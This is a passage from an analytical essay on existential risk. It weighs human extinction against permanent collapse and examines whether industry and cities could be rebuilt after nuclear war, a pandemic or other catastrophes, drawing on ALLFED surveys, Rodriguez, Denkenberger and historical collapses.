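|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long run | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. In the public and student samples, all the results differed significantly from the original except the sterilization result for the US public.

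Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the victims and tend not to think about the long run unless prompted. The zebra and sterilization versions support the first part, since more people found extinction uniquely bad when there were fewer human deaths to think about. The effect of the very good future is harder to interpret. Participants in that version read that the future would be excellent, but also that a full recovery was guaranteed, which readers of the original version might well have doubted. Someone who thinks civilization would never recover from losing 80% of its people has a good reason to call the first difference greater, even if they care a great deal about the long run.

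However, in a separate US sample of 183 people, those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.

The researchers recruited people devoted to reducing existential risk partly through the Effective Altruism Newsletter, and only 28 of them answered the original version. This group is probably the closest match to ALLFED's respondents, who also read a preamble about spreading to the galaxy before they answered. Such people are likely to judge extinction far worse than any catastrophe that allows recovery, but most of the public would not, at least without a prompt.

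### Direct and delayed extinction

A catastrophe can cause extinction directly, within a few years, or leave a collapsed society that a natural disaster wipes out much later. Delayed extinction is close to certain if the collapse lasts long enough. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. At exactly that rate, the risk would be about 0.1% over 1,000 years, 6% over 50,000 years and 68% over a million years.

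Seth Baum has warned that this estimate ignores the fragility of modern civilization. This matters less here, because survivors without industry would live more like the people whose record the estimate is based on.

So almost any permanent collapse eventually becomes an extinction, and counting it as both would count one loss twice. As with Cotton-Barratt and Ord's dictatorship, the case belongs under collapse if the survivors would never have recovered. But if an asteroid killed them after 10,000 years and they would otherwise have rebuilt after 20,000, the asteroid ended their prospects, and the case belongs under extinction. At the rate above, a 20% chance of a collapse lasting 10,000 years would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz group all delayed extinctions with direct ones, which also works as long as nobody counts them again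 under collapse.

### How a nuclear winter could kill everyone

People once feared that radioactivity from a full-scale nuclear war would leave no survivors. Denkenberger and colleagues reject this, because rain removes most of the radioactive material from the air within a few days, and people have lived in Hiroshima and Nagasaki continuously since 1945. They consider hunger the greater danger, because the world stores only about half a year's food, which would not last through years of smoke. They cite an estimate that about 90% of those who survived the war itself would starve, assuming continued trade but no aid, migration or further fighting. That would still leave hundreds of millions of people alive.

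For humanity to go extinct, the remaining people would have to die too. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Hunter-gatherers know how to live without farms or shops, but they don't store food, so they might die when plants and animals became scarce. People in rich countries have stored food and might outlast them, but once that food ran out, they might not know how to live by hunting and gathering.

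Denkenberger and colleagues offer this only as a possible mechanism. It would have to work everywhere, including on coasts where people could still fish and in warm regions where some crops might grow. Many people also fall between the two groups, such as small farmers who store grain and know how to hunt. The eruption of Toba, about 74,000 years ago, is a partial precedent. It may have cooled the world by around 10°C for several years, and everyone alive then was a hunter-gatherer. Researchers once thought that Toba nearly wiped humans out, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that more recent evidence makes this unlikely.

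ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. He cites one model in which a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, and another team's work that predicts less soot and milder effects. He is more concerned that a war would leave humanity less able to deal with other threats. For example, the survivors might be unable to organize a mission to deflect an asteroid. Even so, he thinks total extinction is "a very high bar" for several disasters combined.

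Much higher estimates of extinction risk depend mainly on new technology. A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes put the overall risk before 2100 at 19%, and AI accounts for the largest part of Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe. In a more recent survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. ÓhÉigeartaigh stresses that such figures are subjective and that researchers must "fumble in the dark" because they have no similar extinctions to learn from.

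Whether extinction is a 60%, 100% or 103% loss therefore matters a great deal for AI, but much less for nuclear war. If a war had a 1% chance of killing everyone directly, moving from 60% to 103% would change its estimated loss by less than half a percentage point. Anyone who thinks that nuclear war would destroy a tenth or more of humanity's potential must expect most of that loss to come from what happens to the survivors.

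## Whether industry could be rebuilt after it was lost

Denkenberger and colleagues use the word "industry" broadly in their 2021 paper on losing it. They include complex products such as cars and computers, services such as the internet and global supply chains, and the infrastructure that brings people water, food and shelter. These all depend on one another, and electricity is critical to nearly all of them. In ALLFED's second route, most of this would stop working and never be restored.

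The paper has no threshold at which industry counts as lost. Electricity supply is an unreliable measure, because a blackout can leave every factory intact. In 2013, a sniper attack on a Californian substation disabled 17 transformers that supplied Silicon Valley. Repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million, but California had not lost its industry. Manufacturing output is unreliable too, since it can fall steeply in a recession while all the machines still work. A halt in fuel extraction is more worrying, because machines that run on fuel would stop once stocks ran out, though a society with plenty of hydropower might manage without new fuel. Perhaps the best test is whether people can still make replacements for the machines they rely on. If they can't, each breakdown is permanent, and the loss grows even without another disaster.

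Partial losses are harder to classify. Denkenberger and colleagues model two sizes, a near-total global loss and a sudden loss of about 10%. The European Union accounts for $2.3 trillion of the world's $13.7 trillion of manufacturing, or about 17%. If Europe lost all its industry, the loss would be larger than 10%, but factories elsewhere could supply the machines to rebuild it. Losing a much smaller region could do more lasting damage if it made a component that nobody else could produce. A lot also depends on whether unaffected countries would help the affected ones, do nothing or conquer them, and Denkenberger and colleagues don't know which they would do. One reader of Watson, in *W-risk and the technological wavefront*, thought it might be useful to talk about "stepping down in complexity", because other discussions only asked whether humanity would lose agriculture, science or industry.

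Estimates of how often such losses would happen are also rough. Denkenberger's inputs to the model average 0.3% a year for a near-total loss and 3% a year for a 10% loss, while Sandberg's average 0.09% and 0.4%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of a near-total loss within a century would be about 26% on Denkenberger's figure and 9% on Sandberg's. Published estimates for solar storms, one possible cause, conflict with each other. One is about 0.033% a year for a storm like the Carrington event of 1859, which damaged telegraph lines. Another is 0.1% a year for a solar flare 20 times as powerful. Stronger storms should be rarer than weaker ones, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

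### How a pandemic could shut industry down

Denkenberger and colleagues describe an imaginary pandemic in which one failure leads to the next:

1. Workers at power companies stop coming in because they are ill, dead, in quarantine or afraid.
2. Over several weeks, storms damage parts of the grid. Too few crews are available for quick repairs, so small blackouts begin.
3. The supply of power no longer matches demand. Power stations shut down automatically, and there aren't enough staff to restart them, so a large blackout follows.
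4. Without electricity, the internet, phones, water supply, and oil and gas extraction all fail.
5. Deliveries then fail as well, so spare parts can't reach the grid.
6. People in cities can't get food or water. There is unrest, and many of them leave.
7. People cooperate less and split into smaller and smaller groups, until large-scale civilization collapses.

The fifth step matters most for recovery because the grid and deliveries depend on each other. Before that step, the outage might end once enough staff returned to work, but afterwards someone has to restore several systems at the same time.

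Nobody knows how deadly a pandemic would have to be to cause all this. COVID-19 kept many people at home, but the power stayed on. A government could also send soldiers to fill empty posts. However, Denkenberger and colleagues point out that in a severe enough pandemic, it could be rational for people to abandon work that brought them into close contact with others.

A pandemic would leave equipment undamaged, but a nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could disable electricity across part of a continent. Several such pulses, or an extreme solar storm, might disable it worldwide. Large transformers take months or years to replace even today, when the factories that build them are working. Stored food would probably run out before engineers could restore industry.

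Denkenberger and colleagues suggest some cheap precautions. When small power failures began, governments and search engines could warn people to store water and eat less. A backup radio network could then tell them how large the outage was and that there was a plan. Ten large transmitters and 4,000 small receivers would cost about $5 million and put 80% of the world's population within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's travel without motor vehicles. City dwellers could move to the countryside before fuel ran out and help with the harvest. The early steps of the sequence would still happen, but fewer people would starve, and survivors who had cooperated throughout would be in a better position to rebuild.

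### Feeding people without machines

Modern harvests depend on factory-made fertilizer and machines. Without them, Denkenberger and colleagues expect yields to return to the pre-industrial level of about 1.3 tons of dry food per hectare per year. They think this could still feed everyone.

By a rough calculation, harvests at that yield would be only slightly more than 8 billion people need to eat. The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, which would produce just under 2 billion tons. A person who eats about 2,200 calories a day needs roughly 200 kilograms of dry food a year, so 8 billion people need 1.6 billion tons. Less than a fifth of the harvest would be left for seed, spoilage and the animals that would have to replace tractors. Food would also be hard to deliver, since many people live far from farmland and transport would have largely stopped.

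The proposed solutions are mostly old ones. Farmers could plant more beans and peas, which add nitrogen to the soil, and use wood ash as fertilizer. They could favour crops that yield many calories per hectare, such as potatoes. They could clear forest without power tools by stripping a ring of bark from each tree, letting the tree dry out and burning it. Animals could pull cars, and ships could use sails.

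One of the later studies listed by ALLFED projects that in a nuclear winter, frost would reach deep enough to cut off piped water in the Northern Hemisphere. If sunlight were not blocked, however, the loss of industry would be unlikely to cause human extinction directly, Denkenberger and colleagues think. In that case, most of the long-run loss would depend on whether the survivors' descendants could industrialize again.

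### Fuel

The most common reason for thinking survivors couldn't rebuild industry is a lack of fuel. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humanity had a one-time supply of easily accessible fossil fuels and has used it up, so a second industrial civilization couldn't develop in the same way as the first.

In a 2015 essay, Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote a book about rebuilding civilization from scratch, considered whether an industrial civilization could arise without fossil fuels. His answer was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". Industry needs fossil fuels for heat, as well as for electricity and transport. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes him as saying that smelting metal and making glass, concrete or artificial fertilizer all take a great deal of heat, most of which comes from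 coal, oil and gas.

Without fossil fuels, electricity would be easier to supply than heat. In the passage reproduced in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell imagines a society that connects generators to windmills and waterwheels, later builds hydroelectric dams, and travels by electric train and tram. It would still need some combustion engines, but far fewer than we did. For heat, his best suggestion is wood, which would work only if the population were fairly small.

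He also worries about how people would develop better machines. The first steam engines wasted most of their fuel, but people could afford to run them because coal was cheap. Another excerpt, in *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), raises the question of whether anyone would get to test such wasteful prototypes without easily mined coal, even if later versions would have been efficient. A society could therefore have enough energy to run efficient engines but never develop them.

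Luisa Rodriguez is much more optimistic in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum over two years later. Dartnell supervised the work, and her account of what survivors could build comes largely from his book, so the two don't disagree much about the technology. She points to the North Antelope Rochelle Mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018. That is twice what Great Britain produced in 1850, about a century into its industrial revolution. The coal is close to the surface, so survivors could reach it without advanced technology. They could also make charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and is renewable.

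The mine shows that "used up" is an exaggeration. But its 2018 output came from very large modern machines, and people with picks and horses would get far less from it. The mine may also be empty by the time of a collapse. The video channel A Happier World summarizes the argument of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. If 99% of people died, the 80 million survivors would probably still re-industrialize, though it could take centuries. But easily accessible coal is disappearing rapidly, and without it they would have "an incredibly hard time". On this argument, closing any surface mine before its coal runs out makes a later collapse a little less likely to be permanent.

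Windmills alone wouldn't replace much of this. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator, which produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. An average European way of life takes about 40,000 kilowatt-hours per person a year, so 80 million people would need around 64 million such windmills to live like that. But to start industrializing, they would only need enough energy to make better generators, and a few large dams could supply far more than windmills.

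### Metals, books and trust

Metal seems to be a smaller problem than fuel. Burned coal is gone, but most of the iron and copper people have mined still exists in buildings, machines and rubbish dumps. Denkenberger and colleagues list exhausted minerals as a possible reason for permanent collapse, but add that landfills would contain minerals. Rodriguez expects some iron and steel to last for thousands of years, and survivors could melt down scrap long before they learned to smelt ore.

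Other materials fall in between. Industry needs sulphuric acid to make fertilizer and many other products, but most of the sulphur in easily accessible volcanic deposits is gone. Survivors could get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, but this takes more chemistry. Phosphorus is also difficult, because much of what farmers put on their fields washes away. Crushed bones would be enough on a small scale, but large farms would need mined phosphate.

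Surviving machines would also be useful as models and tools. Rodriguez's example is the precision screw, which took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement. A survivor who found one in an abandoned workshop could use it to cut many more. In the 1980s, a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since repeated this. But they all had enough to eat while they worked and could read detailed instructions.

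Survivors might learn how to rebuild industry from books. Of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries, about 700,000 are in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an alliance with a nuclear power. About 80,000 are in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare, and books in dry places could last for centuries. It's hard to imagine a war that destroyed every book on basic physics and chemistry.

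A society can have information without being able to use it. People mostly stopped building with concrete after the Romans and didn't resume until 1824, although the Pantheon stood in Rome the whole time. Inhabitants of one group of islands in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stuck there for generations. Rodriguez replies that neither society had our libraries. But much practical skill passes from person to person, and small groups tend to lose it. Most pupils end up a little worse than their teacher, and in a small group there may be nobody who does better. Losing skills this way would be most dangerous in the first few generations, when the population would be smallest.

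Rebuilding industry would also depend on trust, since steelmaking needs miners, transport workers and buyers who expect each other to keep their agreements. The Long Now Foundation quotes Alexander Rose, then its executive director, as saying that aqueducts are worthless "without a society around them to maintain, contextualize, and protect them". Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that the trauma of a catastrophe, and the kinds of people who survived it, could make the loss of knowledge permanent. Rodriguez thinks that many institutions and values would survive, since some of today's are centuries or even millennia old.

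She also considers whether the survivors might reject technology because they blamed it for the catastrophe. This would prevent recovery only if every group rejected nearly all technology for thousands of years. Any group that adopted it would gain an advantage over the rest, and enforcing a ban for that long would probably require surveillance and weapons that a pre-industrial society couldn't make. Her argument seems right, and it suggests that survivors' distrust of each other would be a more serious obstacle to recovery than their distrust of technology.

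### Whether the first industrial revolution was luck

Even with enough fuel and knowledge, people might not industrialize. Farming began independently in several places, but industry began only once, in Britain. According to a summary of his talk *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, the philosopher Karim Jebari takes this as a reason to expect survivors to recover agriculture but not necessarily industry. China and Bengal seem to have had most of what people usually consider necessary for an industrial revolution, but neither had one. To Jebari, this suggests that industry depended on further conditions and was something of a "lucky shot".

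Rodriguez gives a different explanation for why industrialization began independently only once. By the 18th century, ideas and goods travelled so widely that other countries copied Britain before they had time to industrialize on their own. Farming had several chances to begin separately because it started among people who had no contact with one another. A single industrial revolution is therefore about what we would expect whether industrialization is easy or hard.

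The near misses are better evidence, but scholars interpret them in opposite ways. About a thousand years ago, China under the Song dynasty had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machines and rapidly growing iron production. The growth stalled in the 13th century, when the dynasty fell. Some scholars think China only needed better luck. Others think it lacked something Britain had, such as the combination of cheap coal and high wages that made it profitable to replace workers with machines.

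Survivors would also know, as Song China did not, that steam engines and electric motors were possible, and they might have broken ones to study. If the rare part of the industrial revolution was having the ideas, they could skip it. If it was having a reason to invest in machines, they might never repair the engines, because a poor society with plenty of cheap labour might have no use for them.

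### How long it might take

People who estimate recovery times don't always mean the same thing by recovery. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that the term has no standard definition and proposes defining it as regaining just enough technology for a civilization to be able to cause its own collapse. Rodriguez means something close to present-day technology. A society with steam trains and coal mines would have rebuilt industry, but it wouldn't yet have recovered in either sense. Recovery time also depends on where survivors start. *How long until recovery after collapse?*, part of a continuing review of research on collapse, divides the return to industry into three stages: from hunting and gathering to early farming, then to a complex pre-industrial society, and finally to industry. Survivors who kept their farms and towns would have only the last stage left.

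Rodriguez provides the most detailed estimate. An interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* says she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, although she had joined 80,000 Hours by then. She starts from a severe case in which the survivors' descendants have to live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return within years if the climate is suitable, then asks how long industry would take.

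She guesses that if history ran again from the start of farming, industry would take 10,000 years on average to develop, with a 90% chance of taking between 500 and 30,000 years. This assumes the chance of industrialization is the same every year. A more pessimistic version assumes that we were lucky and that only one history in ten would have industrialized as soon as ours did, which raises the average to about 90,000 years.

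She next estimates how much faster or slower things would go the second time:

| Influence on recovery | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

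Multiplying the low figures gives about 2.7, and the high ones give 90. She divides her two averages by these numbers and gets 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one.

These ranges are too narrow because they include her uncertainty about the speed-up but not the wide range around each average. A history that would have taken 30,000 years the first time would take about 11,000 at the slowest speed, not 3,700. Most of the speed-up also comes from institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without them, the better case becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. So the estimate depends less on coal or libraries than on whether survivors of a collapse and their descendants would keep habits such as respect for property and scientific testing.

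Her probability of recovery, 97% to 99.99%, also assumes that people will certainly recover if they survive for long enough. She calculates only the chance that no natural disaster kills everyone before they have had time to recover, using a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year. The calculation leaves out permanent obstacles, such as a lack of fuel for the first engines, so it can't be used to rebut someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of such an obstacle.

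The estimate is also sensitive to the natural extinction risk. The research behind Rodriguez's figure supports several upper limits, depending on the evidence used. Based only on how long *Homo sapiens* has existed, the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. People would have about a 68% chance of surviving a wait of 33,000 years if the risk were 1 in 87,000, but only about a 9% chance if it were 1 in 14,000. Rodriguez's table gives 32% for the 1 in 14,000 case, which seems to be a mistake.

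She warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong. By the time she posted it, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when she wrote it, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for a very long time.

Other writers mostly judge the chance of recovery without giving numbers. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, said in a comment on A Happier World's summary that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. In a passage in *Existential risk and future of humanity* (2020), Ord argues that civilization would probably survive even a global catastrophe that killed 25% to 50% of people, because medieval Europe recovered from plagues that killed that share regionally. This gives some reassurance about recovering from mass deaths, but less about rebuilding industry, because medieval Europe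 had no electricity grid to restart.

### What a delay costs

If industry came back after 1,000 years, how much potential would humanity have lost? As in the earlier example of a thousand-year setback, assume a fixed end date and equal value in every year with industry. Years without industry are worth nothing. Let *D* be the delay, *T* the time left and *r* the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes during the delay. If an industrial society would have avoided those natural risks, the loss is

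*L* = 1 − (1 − *D*/*T*) × e^(−*rD*)

The first bracket is the share of time that remains after the delay. The last term is the chance that people survive it. For a delay of 1,000 years, the results are:

| Yearly natural risk | Loss if the future is a million years | Loss if the future is a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1.24% | 1.14% |
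| 1 in 14,000 | 6.99% | 6.89% |

If the future lasts a billion years, nearly all of the loss comes from the chance of extinction, even at the lowest natural risk. The loss from the lost time is even smaller if life without industry has some value.

A longer delay would lose more of the future's value, but perhaps less than people would expect. At a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, a delay of 33,000 years would lose about 6.9% of the value of the million-year future and 3.7% of the billion-year one. By comparison, a 10% chance of losing industry forever would be a loss of 9.9%, if industry accounts for 99% of the future's value, as in the earlier table of invented figures. The average answer in ALLFED's conference poll was 16% for a global loss of industry, which is hard to explain by a delay of a few thousand years unless the natural risk is very high. People who gave answers of that size were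 presumably worried about permanent loss or other lasting damage.

One such kind of damage is having to go through a dangerous period again. Suppose that an industrial society has a 10% chance of destroying itself before it becomes secure, and that we have already survived about half of that danger, leaving a risk of about 5%. Descendants who had to rebuild after a collapse would face the full 10%, which is a loss of about 5% even if they rebuilt quickly. This is roughly 25 times the loss from a 1,000-year delay to the million-year future at the lowest natural risk.

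Another collapse could follow the first recovery, and each attempt to rebuild would use up more resources. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* emphasizes this problem, and Rodriguez agrees that there may be enough resources for one or a few recoveries but perhaps not for many. Survivors who rebuilt with the last easily mined coal would leave none for the next attempt. An estimate that stops at the first recovery could therefore understate the loss.

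### Evidence that could change the estimates

Some of the disagreement is about things researchers could measure. Geologists could map the coal that people could reach with hand tools and animals, and estimate how much of it will be left in 2050 or 2100. If plenty of it were near good farmland and rivers, the argument that a lack of fuel would make the loss permanent would be much weaker. Rodriguez's example of a single huge mine would be less reassuring if nearly all of the coal were in a few remote pits that needed constant pumping.

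Experiments could test the claims about knowledge. Denkenberger and colleagues want to try survival instructions on untrained people and measure how much food they could grow by hand. In a harder test, a group would try to make a working lathe and generator with only scrap, charcoal and ordinary library books. Failure would suggest that some essential skills aren't in the books. If the group succeeded, that would show the skills can survive in print, but not that hungry people who distrusted their neighbours would also succeed.

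Historians could help determine how much industrialization depended on luck. If Song China's growth stopped mainly because of war, many societies could probably industrialize given a longer peace. If growth was already slowing because labour was cheap and machines were unprofitable, Jebari's doubts look stronger, and survivors might remain farmers even with a full library.

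## What losing cities means and whether they would return

ALLFED's third route is the permanent loss of "anthropological civilization", explained in the survey as "basically cities". Denkenberger and colleagues add a second meaning, "cooperation outside the clan", in their 2021 paper on the loss of industry. They also take four signs of collapse from Coates's *Risks and threats to civilization, humankind, and the earth* (2009): exclusively short-term thinking, the end of long-distance trade, widespread conflict and the breakdown of government.

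A place can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) quotes Stanley Casson's account of Istanbul in 1918, about three weeks after the civil authorities stopped working. The electricity kept failing, the water was unsafe, corpses lay in the streets, and many of the police lived on blackmail. Casson called the city "dead", but it was still a city and it recovered.

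Suppose instead that such conditions lasted for generations and rival warlords ruled the world's remaining towns, each with 20,000 people and a market where unrelated families traded. By the survey's wording, humanity would have kept at least some cities and some cooperation outside the clan. But if nobody traded between distant towns or planned beyond the next raid, all four of Coates's signs would be present, unless a warlord counts as a government.

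Conversely, people could lose cities but still cooperate. A league of farming villages, none with more than a thousand people, might keep the peace and trade across a continent. Two respondents who both feared "losing anthropological civilization" could have been imagining these two different worlds.

### What made the first cities different

Archaeology suggests why someone might equate cities with cooperation outside the clan. "The Urban Revolution" (Childe, 1950) describes how the first cities grew out of farming villages. A typical village in prehistoric Europe had 200 to 400 people, because everyone had to live within walking distance of the fields. Nearly everyone produced food. A metalworker could make a full-time living only by travelling from village to village, which meant giving up his clan's protection.

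About 5,000 years ago, irrigated farming in the valleys of the Nile, the Indus, and the Tigris and Euphrates began to produce enough spare food to support specialists who stayed in one place. Boats and carts could bring this food to a few centres. The cities that grew there were about ten times as large as any known village of the earlier period. Childe estimates that Sumerian cities, in what is now Iraq, had 7,000 to 20,000 people.

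He lists ten features that distinguished the earliest cities from villages:

1. a larger and denser population;
2. full-time craftsmen, merchants, officials and priests;
3. taxes or tithes that concentrated the farmers' surplus;
4. monumental public buildings;
5. a ruling class that did no manual work;
6. writing and systems of numbers;
7. arithmetic, geometry and astronomy;
8. sophisticated styles of art by specialist artists;
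9. regular long-distance trade in raw materials;
10. a state to which people belonged because of where they lived, not who their relatives were.

Childe's tenth feature concerns the link to the clan. A craftsman could live safely among strangers because the state protected him. Coates's signs include the loss of the ninth and tenth features, so the warlords' towns would have a city's population but lack much of what Childe thought held a city together.

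These features might not disappear or return together. *Criteria of Complexity in Evolution*, a cross-cultural test of Childe's list, reports that the features went together more closely in a database of prehistoric societies than in its author's earlier study. But many simple societies had already learned about the achievements of complex ones, and survivors of a global collapse would be in a similar position. A village of 300 people could have books, a calendar and algebra, so these would be poor evidence that cities were returning.

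### Collapse without the loss of cities

Tainter defines collapse as a loss of complexity rather than of cities. Complexity includes a society's size, the number of its distinct parts and specialized roles, and the ways it holds them together. He says a society collapses when it rapidly loses a significant amount of complexity that it had maintained, or been developing towards, for more than one or two generations. A society of villagers who become wandering foragers has collapsed in this sense, even if it never had a city. This definition is still influential, and Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, uses it to introduce theories of collapse.

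A city can also survive a collapse. Teotihuacan, in Mexico, had about 125,000 people before it collapsed around the year 700, and it lost at least three quarters of them within 50 years. If 30,000 remained, it was still larger than Childe's Sumerian cities, although its residents were dividing up grand rooms and sealing doorways.

By Tainter's definition, a collapse takes no more than a few decades, but *How Civilizations Fall* objects that many of his examples took centuries. The objection matters for a theory of why societies collapse, but much less for measuring lost potential. If cities disappeared over 300 years and never returned, nearly as much of the long-run future would be lost as if they had disappeared in 30.

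In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo argue against defining collapse as a loss of complexity, because losing complexity isn't always bad. The end of the European colonial empires would count as a collapse under that definition, and most people would celebrate it. They propose instead that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet most people's basic needs, in a way that is hard to reverse. Their main example is the Classic Maya. Scholars agree that the power of the Maya's divine kings declined greatly, but disagree about whether Maya society collapsed. Under Steel and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether the population fell because people died of hunger, disease and war, or because they moved somewhere better.

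Whether basic needs are met is a good test of harm to the people alive at the time, but it doesn't measure the loss of future potential that concerns ALLFED. If people gradually left the cities for well-fed villages and never built another city, no basic need would have gone unmet. Someone who expects humanity to settle the galaxy would still see an enormous loss.

### How few cities would count as none

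ALLFED did not tell respondents how much loss would count as losing cities worldwide. A respondent could have pictured New York and Shanghai empty, which is much more likely than the end of every town on Earth.

If size alone defines a city, the loss of all cities is a demanding threshold. In the earlier case, 99% of people die and 80 million survive. If only 5% of the survivors lived in towns of 10,000, there would be 400 such towns, each as large as some of the first cities. If only 1% did, there would be 80. Humanity would still have cities by Childe's standard, though most survivors would live outside them.

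A few surviving cities might be enough for cities to return in the long run. Childe points out that the people who built later cities in Europe and Asia could use calendars and techniques from the older centres. They could also trade metal and timber to those centres for food, which supported specialists of their own. One surviving group of cities could help others to grow in the same way.

This suggests a low threshold, by which humanity has lost its cities only if no settlement anywhere combines several thousand residents, full-time specialists who live on other people's harvests, and some authority that protects people who aren't related to one another. The last condition would make the warlords' towns a borderline case. A respondent with this threshold in mind should give permanent loss a much lower probability than one thinking of today's big cities.

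### Cities without industry

People lived in cities for nearly 5,000 years before the first steam-powered factory. Humanity could therefore lose industry and keep its cities, as the second route on ALLFED's list implies. The third route includes the loss of industry, on the assumption that industry can't last without cities.

That assumption seems sound if "cities" has its ordinary meaning. A power station can stand far from any city, but it needs spare parts, trained engineers and many customers, and scattered villages could hardly supply all three. The assumption is weaker if we define the loss by Coates's signs, because a warlord might keep an oil field and a few factories running for decades during widespread conflict.

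The two losses can happen in either order. In the pandemic described earlier, the power fails first and hunger then drives people out of the cities. Denkenberger and colleagues expect that most infrastructure and industry would still work if smoke blocked the sun. Hunger could then empty a city whose factories were undamaged, and the factories would stop for lack of workers.

Recovery has a more definite order, since cities would almost certainly have to return before industry could. As an invented example, suppose a war has a 10% chance of reducing humanity to villages, cities then have a 95% chance of returning, and industry has an 80% chance of returning if cities do.

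| Final outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cities never return | 0.5% |
| Cities return, but industry never does | 1.9% |
| Both return | 7.6% |
| The war never reduces humanity to villages | 90% |

In this example, the permanent loss of industry has a total probability of 2.4%. This includes the 0.5% for the permanent loss of cities, which a respondent must not count twice. If industry needs cities, the permanent loss of cities cannot be more likely than the permanent loss of industry.

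How much worse it would be to lose cities as well as industry depends on what makes the future valuable. If nearly all of its value is in space, a world of pre-industrial cities is worth little more than a world of villages. Someone who values literature and philosophy for their own sake might disagree. Confucius and many other Chinese philosophers developed their ideas long before industry, in the centuries of disunity after the Western Chou dynasty fell, and partly in response to the disorder around them.

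### How often cities have come back

Cities seem to have begun independently at least twice. Childe treats Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus valley and the Maya as four independent cases. The first three may have shared some ideas, because they were on connected continents and Mesopotamia traded with the Indus valley. But the Maya built cities about 3,000 years later, with no known contact with the others and without metal tools, ploughs, wheels or sailing boats. These separate origins make it harder to see cities as a stroke of luck, as Jebari sees the industrial revolution.

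The people who built the first cities came from societies in which people relied on their clans for safety. Denkenberger and colleagues worry in their 2022 paper that a catastrophe could permanently destroy trust. Distrust of strangers could delay the return of cities, but it didn't stop people from building the first ones.

Medieval Europe kept its cities through the Black Death, which shows that cities can survive enormous numbers of deaths but not that people would rebuild them once they were gone.

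For evidence about rebuilding, the regional collapses that Tainter describes are more useful:

| Place and approximate start | What collapsed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2181 BC | Central government | Order began to return after 50 years, but the provinces lost their last independence only around 1870 BC |
| Central Anatolia, 1204 BC | The Hittite Empire and its towns | No urban settlements for a century or more, then a new and unrelated empire |
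| Greece, 1200 BC | Palaces, writing and most settlements | A dark age of several centuries before the cities of classical Greece |
| China, 771 BC | The unity of the Western Chou | Rival states until reunification in 221 BC |
| Southern Mesopotamia, AD 600s to 900s | Irrigation and many towns | Mainly nomads in much of the area until modern times |
| Southern Maya lowlands, AD 700s to 900 | Most large cities | Forest grew over the ruins |

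The cases from Egypt and China are mostly about government, so their recovery times measure how long it took to reunite a country rather than how long people lived without cities. Greece is closer to what ALLFED has in mind. Archaeologists have found 320 settlements there that were occupied in the 13th century BC, but only 40 that were occupied in the 11th, and estimates of the population decline range from 75% to 90%. Even so, cities came back within several centuries.

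By the 11th or 12th century, the occupied area of Mesopotamia had shrunk to about 6% of what it had been 500 years earlier. But people who wanted to live in a city could go to Baghdad or elsewhere, so the decline doesn't show that people had lost the ability to build cities. The same is true of the Maya lowlands if many people moved away.

If the whole world took a thousand years to regain cities, the delay itself would be a small loss, as it would be for industry. The loss would be large only if cities were gone for far longer or the survivors rebuilt a worse world.

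### Why regional collapses may mislead

No catastrophe has ever removed cities from the whole world. When the Mycenaean palaces burned in Greece, Egypt still had scribes and craftsmen. After a global loss, survivors would have no functioning cities to learn or buy from. They could still learn a good deal from books and ruins, but no city could send them grain after a bad harvest.

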